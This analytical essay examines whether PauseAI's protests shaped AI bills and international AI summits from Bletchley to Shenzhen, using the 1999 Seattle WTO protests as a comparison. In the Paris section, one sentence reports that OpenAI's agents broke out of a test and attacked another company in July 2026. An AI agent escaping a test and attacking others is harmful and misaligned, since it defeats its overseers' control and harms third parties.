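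The content of the bills is only slightly more helpful. Schiff's requirement of approval before release resembles PauseAI's proposal that companies release a model only once it is clearly safe. But Sam Altman suggested a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023, the same month as the first protests, so the idea had reached Congress without them. The bill that PauseAI US promoted in April 2026, the AI Risk Evaluation Act, would have put evaluations under the Department of Energy. All three later proposals name the Commerce Department instead, which is a small sign that their drafters were following someone other than PauseAI US.

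Interviews with the staff who wrote the bills would be better evidence, particularly if the interviewer asked whom they had heard from and only then mentioned protest. Rainfall data might also help a little. Irreplaceable held all its walkouts on 20 October, so a researcher could check whether legislators from cities where it rained that day were slower to support the bills. But with 50 cities instead of 542 counties, the researcher could detect only a very large effect.

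PauseAI US could measure the effect of constituent visits more reliably by copying Bergan's randomized design. It could list 200 congressional offices, randomly choose half, and send constituents to those several months before the rest. If 10% of the offices not yet visited backed a given bill, and visits raised support by 12 percentage points, as telephone calls did in Michigan, the trial would have about a two-in-three chance of detecting the difference. Volunteers would have to leave 100 offices alone for months, which is a lot to ask of people who think time is running out.

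Even a successful bill would not give the protesters the treaty that was their main request, because a regulator in the Commerce Department can't negotiate one with China.

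## Protests timed to international summits

Only governments can make a treaty, and they usually have to meet to negotiate one, so PauseAI has planned many of its protests around international summits. PauseAI's *Why we need AI Safety Summits* argues that a summit is the only way to achieve a true pause. Besides the Montreal Protocol, it cites the 2001 Stockholm Convention, under which governments banned or severely restricted several toxic chemicals, including DDT.

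Summits also have practical advantages for a small movement. The date is known months ahead, so a dozen people in each of several countries can protest on the same day and make one news story. Reporters are already covering the subject, and those who can't get into the meeting need something else to write about. The ministers who could start treaty talks are in one place, sometimes before the summit's text is finished. For instance, before the G20 leaders meet near Miami on 14 December 2026, their senior officials will spend three days trying to settle the remaining disagreements, according to The Miami Focal's *Doral Prepares for Final Sherpa Meeting Ahead of G20 Leaders' Summit* (2026).

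By the time a summit opens, officials are mostly arguing over wording, because the host chose the subject long before. Switzerland will hold the next AI summit in June 2027. ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) records that Swiss officials helped run an invitation-only roundtable about it on 1 April 2026, nearly fifteen months ahead. By August the government had published a theme and two priorities. A protest about the theme at the summit itself would come ten months after that.

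The table covers five meetings that dealt with AI and a sixth, in Shenzhen, where protesters hoped two presidents would discuss it.

| Meeting | Protest | Main demand | Outcome | Demand in the text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Outside the fence; size unclear | Immediate pause; ban on superintelligence | Declaration on AI risks by 28 countries; two more summits | No, but the danger is |
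| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | 13 countries, a week earlier; about 20 people in London | Treaty talks towards a pause | Promises by 16 companies; statement by 27 countries | Only a weak, voluntary relative of it |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | 18 cities announced; about 20 people in London | Safety as the main subject; a treaty | Statement that the US and Britain refused to sign | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Petition and emails | Compulsory testing; enforceable rules | No binding limits on frontier AI | No |
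| Chapel Hill, 1–2 September 2026 | 150 to several hundred people near the venue | No single demand; many complaints about data centres | Principles that favour existing rules over new ones | No |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | About 150 people in San Francisco | US–China treaty against superintelligence | No treaty | No |

### Did PauseAI bring about the first summit?

PauseAI says its original goal was to convince one government to hold a summit on AI safety, and that the British government announced one "just 5 weeks after the first PauseAI protest". Most readers will take this to mean that PauseAI caused the announcement, though the group doesn't say so outright.

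The five weeks don't match PauseAI's own records. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit on 7 June 2023, according to Caribbean News Global's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*. The earliest protest on PauseAI's list began on 19 May, less than three weeks before the announcement, and the Brussels protest that the group usually calls its first was fifteen days before it. PauseAI may have counted from its launch instead, which was a month before the Brussels protest according to *rag tag group* (2023), a blog's copy of a news report about that protest.

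A shorter gap between a protest and a government's decision to host a summit makes the timing more striking, but it also makes it less likely that the protest influenced the decision. Governments seldom respond to a five-person protest in another country by deciding within two weeks to host a world summit. In Brussels, PauseAI (2023) did ask for such a summit, but it addressed governments in general and "the EU, specifically", which Britain had left three years earlier.

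A good deal else happened that spring:

- 22 March: the Future of Life Institute published its open letter calling for a pause.
- April: the British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI models, with an initial £100 million.
- 19–21 May: leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, met in Hiroshima and agreed to hold talks on governing AI.
- 19–23 May: PauseAI protested in London, San Francisco and Brussels.
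- 24 May: Sunak met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis in Downing Street. Altman also spoke at University College London that day, where the students with the "don't build AGI" signs were waiting for him.
- 30 May: hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence warning about extinction.
- 7 June: Sunak announced the summit, just before meeting President Biden in Washington.

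The announcement mentions several of these events, including the G7 talks and Sunak's meeting with the three chief executives. The version in Business News Wales' *UK to Host First Global Summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also refers to a warning by "dozens of leading experts" the week before. Five days after the announcement, Sunak told technology leaders that he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI regulation, according to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023). Given that aim and his meeting with the heads of three leading AI companies, he had little need of a protest to prompt him to hold a summit.

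The protests and the summit probably had a common cause. GPT-4 and the scientists' warnings alarmed both Joep Meindertsma's first recruits and British ministers within the same few months, so the two events would likely have happened close together even if neither influenced the other. PauseAI's goal could also easily have been met by chance, since a summit held by any government would have counted. Emails or briefings from Downing Street that discussed the May protests would be real evidence of influence, but none seem to have come to light.

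### Bletchley Park and Seoul

PauseAI protested at Bletchley Park on the summit's first day, calling on policymakers to ban superintelligence and pause frontier AI at once. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had already said that a pause "would be premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls", according to PauseAI's press release (PauseAI, 2023). The group also asked companies to say publicly that they would rather not build such systems if that were a viable option. This was an early form of the conditional pause that Michaël Trazzi's marchers demanded in 2026.

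Delegates to the Bletchley summit are unlikely to have noticed the protest. Rowley (2023), in *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…*, describes high metal fences, road blocks and police on foot, bicycles and horses. She couldn't get close enough to see the grass, but being shut out gave her time to cover the protesters. She reported their placard, "Don't race if you don't know how to steer", and interviewed Kabir Kumar, who said he wanted his eight-year-old sister to live to become an adult. Her article brought the protest to newspaper readers in north London, which has some value, but those readers weren't negotiating the summit's declaration.

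All 28 countries at Bletchley, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic" harm from AI and the problem of keeping AI in line with human intentions. The governments thus agreed with much of what the protesters said about the risks, but adopted none of the measures they called for. The protest deserves little credit for the declaration's wording, because the governments had planned to discuss these risks months earlier.

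PauseAI wanted a treaty from the Seoul summit. It also had the more modest aim of persuading ministers to attend, since some weren't planning to go to what the organisers had called a "virtual mini summit". In London, TIME found about 20 people outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, chanting "stop the race, it's not safe". Protesting outside a minister's office made more sense than protesting in South Korea, because the minister would decide in London whether to go and what to say.

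The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed in Seoul, came closer to a protest demand than anything else from these meetings. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below certain thresholds. This is a kind of conditional halt, but each company sets its own thresholds and faces no penalty for ignoring them. The protests took place eight days before the summit, and sixteen companies are unlikely to have agreed on the text in that time.

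PauseAI still made use of the Seoul commitments. In 2025, it held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind, accusing the company of breaking them. Even a weak pledge can help protesters later, because they can compare what a company does with what it signed.

### "Action" instead of "Safety" in Paris

At Bletchley, France had agreed to host the next major summit in November 2024. It postponed the meeting to February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit, leaving "Safety" out of the name. The agenda's five headings covered jobs, trust, AI that serves the public, how countries should govern AI together, and innovation and culture. Safety had no heading of its own and presumably came under trust.

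PauseAI reports that Anne Bouverot, the French president's envoy for the summit, dismissed "alarmist discourse" about extinction, compared AI with calculators, and likened fears about it to those about the millennium bug. She was certain that AI was "not going to replace us, but rather help us".

PauseAI's *Next International Protest* responded mainly to the agenda. It said that giving safety so little time was a mistake when AI was advancing so quickly, and asked delegates to work on treaties and international bodies to enforce them. It didn't answer Bouverot's weakest point, her comparison with calculators. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, which no calculator has ever done.

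The group announced protests in eighteen cities, from Trondheim to N'Djaména. Jones reported in *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI* that on the Sunday before the summit, about 20 people stood in Parliament Square to call for an "AI Pause Treaty". The London protest before the Seoul summit had drawn at least as many. A draft of the summit's statement had already leaked, and it contained very little about safety.

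About 60 countries signed the final text on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States refused, and Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech against paralysing the technology with regulation. Britain didn't sign either, complaining that the text contained too little on global governance and national security. That complaint sounds a little like the protesters', but ministers gave no sign that the protests had prompted it.

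The change of name may have been partly a backlash against dire warnings, since Bouverot was clearly reacting to somebody's. But she would have heard them from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the British government long before she heard them from a few dozen protesters. The word "alarmist" is also weak evidence of hostility, because Sunak told reporters at Bletchley that "it's important not to be alarmist" after devoting two days to catastrophic risks.

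French interests explain more. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* observes that each summit reflected its host, with Bletchley focusing on existential risk and Paris on economic and social effects. France had a promising AI company, Mistral, and President Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. A government with those plans would have wanted a different kind of meeting even without protests. Donald Trump's return to power in 2025 can explain America's refusal to sign but not the new name, which PauseAI was already complaining about in 2024.

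The Paris summit does count against protest in a narrower way. PauseAI asked for the summit to focus on safety, a smaller request than a pause, and did not get it. The group could not keep safety on the agenda once the host had lost interest.

### New Delhi, Chapel Hill and Shenzhen

For the India AI Impact Summit, PauseAI asked supporters to sign a petition and email their policymakers, and said each would take about a minute. PauseAI's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) offered email campaigns for thirteen countries, but not for India, the host. The demands included compulsory independent safety tests, international oversight with enforcement powers, and binding commitments, but not a pause.

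PauseAI argued that hundreds of people writing from a dozen countries would be "a political fact". It would be a minor one, because an email that takes a minute to send is weak evidence of how much the sender cares. The group held its street protests just after the summit, when the leaders had already left New Delhi. It protested outside the European Parliament on 23 February and in London on 28 February, and at these protests it did ask for a pause.

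The protest in Chapel Hill, where flyers had offered students $30 to turn up, was much less about the future of AI. Isabelle Lynn of Sunrise UNC told ABC11 that her group was "basically here to make noise" and to show the university's chancellor and the "tech billionaires" that people were paying attention. Protesters blocked the street, and police put up barricades. These also held back Lochlan McQueen, a student who hopes to work in AI and would have loved to see the speakers, including Altman.

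The American government had settled its position before they arrived. On the first day, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that Washington would press other countries not to create new bodies to govern AI, while Canada would argue for more attention to trust and safety. In their joint statement, G20 (2026) ministers called on countries to make their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty", while "allowing for engagement in international discussions". The last phrase looks like a concession to Canada and others with similar views.

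The ministers also agreed on a longer list of aims, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*. Under these principles, governments should use existing regulations where possible and add new ones only to fill gaps. They should also consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption", which is close to the opposite of the case for a pause. Neither document mentions the water or electricity that data centres use. The ministers did complain of "overly burdensome permitting processes", and residents often use permitting to delay data centres.

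The agreed summit text has no legal force, but Stan points out that governments will still cite it when they act at home, so it can make protesters' work harder. It could have made their work easier if their side had written it.

In November, Trazzi's group timed a protest to a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the two leaders who matter most for a treaty. About 150 people gathered outside OpenAI in San Francisco on Saturday the 14th, according to Skai.gr's *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026), several times as many as at the group's September rally. They wanted the two leaders to negotiate a ban on superintelligence at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, argued, as treaty supporters usually do, that any company or country that slowed down alone would fall behind.

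By Thursday, both Trump and Xi had stated their positions on AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned of harm to innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reported that Trump also promised to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI.

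Xi's words were closer to the marchers' wishes, but China had proposed an international organisation for AI cooperation in 2025, so he didn't need the San Francisco march to prompt him. "Human control" also falls far short of a ban. The episode shows that any protest for a treaty has difficulty influencing foreign governments. Marchers in America may be able to make an American politician worry about votes, but they can't put that pressure on Xi. The Paris organisers tried to get round this by planning a march from the American embassy to the Chinese one, though an ambassador can do little more than report the march to his or her government.

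### The World Trade Organization in Seattle

The best-known summit protest took place in Seattle, where trade ministers from the World Trade Organization (WTO) began meeting on 30 November 1999 to launch a new round of negotiations. High Country News reported a crowd of 40,000 to 60,000 on the opening day, including environmentalists and trade unionists. Police used tear gas and rubber bullets, and the ministers went home four days later without agreeing on anything.

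Most specialists blame governments for the failure of the World Trade Organization's Seattle talks. But protesters have good reason to remember Seattle as a victory, and some outsiders agree. In *The World Trade Organization and the Seattle Talks*, a business school case study, Hannan, McMillan and colleagues (2002) write that waves of protest "sidelined" the meeting.

Bayne (2000), in *Why Did Seattle Fail?*, weighed three possible causes of the meeting's failure: disruption by campaigners, weakness in the WTO's organisation, and mistakes by governments. He found governments most to blame, especially the United States and the European Union. Lanoszka and Pardi, in *WTO Ministerial Meeting in Seattle (November 1999)*, also attribute the failure more to differences between states than to the protests. According to the Wilson Center, members put forward 802 proposals in the fifteen months before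 the meeting and approved none. The WTO's own history blames poor preparation, an explanation the organisation could be expected to prefer to defeat by protesters. But even Public Citizen's *1999 WTO Ministerial Seattle*, a campaigners' account, credits opposition from "civil society and governments around the world".

The protests may still have made the disagreements worse. With unions in the streets, President Clinton told a Seattle newspaper that he would ultimately favour trade sanctions against countries that violated labour standards. Many developing countries thought such standards were an excuse to keep out their goods, and his remark hardened their opposition. If the protests did have this effect, it was because the host government wanted to please some of the protesters. AI protesters have had no host like that since Bletchley, and even there the host had ruled out a pause.

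More importantly, the Seattle protesters wanted to prevent an agreement, whereas AI protesters want governments to reach a difficult one. WTO members decide by consensus, so a few determined governments could block a deal, and a failed meeting served many of the protesters' aims. If AI protesters shut down a summit, they would lose a place where governments could negotiate a treaty, and governments that oppose global rules would be happy. Low turnout is also a problem, since even the lower estimate for Seattle is forty times the highest one for London in November 2026.

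Hosts also learned from Seattle to keep protesters away. The WTO's ministers next met in 2001 in Doha, the capital of Qatar, which let in few campaigners. At that meeting, the ministers launched the round of negotiations they had failed to launch in Seattle.

### Doral and Geneva

The G20 leaders will meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at Trump National Doral, a golf resort owned by the president's family. Ceballos (2026), in *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, reports that local experts think AI may be a major topic. Officials plan security checkpoints (WSVN, *County and city officials, law enforcement join Secret Service to discuss traffic*, 2026) and a designated protest area (The Miami Focal, *Miami-Dade Braces for G20 Summit*, 2026). As of 5 December, no AI group seems to have announced a protest there. The case for protesting there is weak, because the host rejected global AI regulation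 in November and protesters for other causes will compete for the same reporters.

The Geneva AI Summit, on 21 and 22 June 2027, is a better prospect for a protest. No plans for one seem to be public yet either, but plenty of people in Geneva know how to organise one. In June 2026 thousands marched there against a G7 summit in France, as Euronews' *Thousands protest G7 in Geneva* (2026) reported. Swissinfo's *Geneva G7 counter-summit debates perils of AI* describes a meeting on AI that critics held themselves, and a coalition of 60 organisations that intends to carry on. Some of the June marchers smashed windows and set a car on fire. PauseAI could join a much larger crowd in Geneva than it has ever had, but it would have no control over what that crowd did.

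Campaigners can make requests before June. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from Switzerland's Federal Office of Communications, gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and the priorities as prosperity and trustworthy use, but says the framework is open enough to take account of new developments. The office has invited civil society to consultations before the summit. *Collective Stewardship* (2026), the Global Network Initiative's account of a workshop in May, reports that Swiss officials had come partly to listen. PauseAI could ask them for one session on how countries would verify a pause. The request is small enough for a host to grant, but it has to reach Swiss officials before the programme is full.
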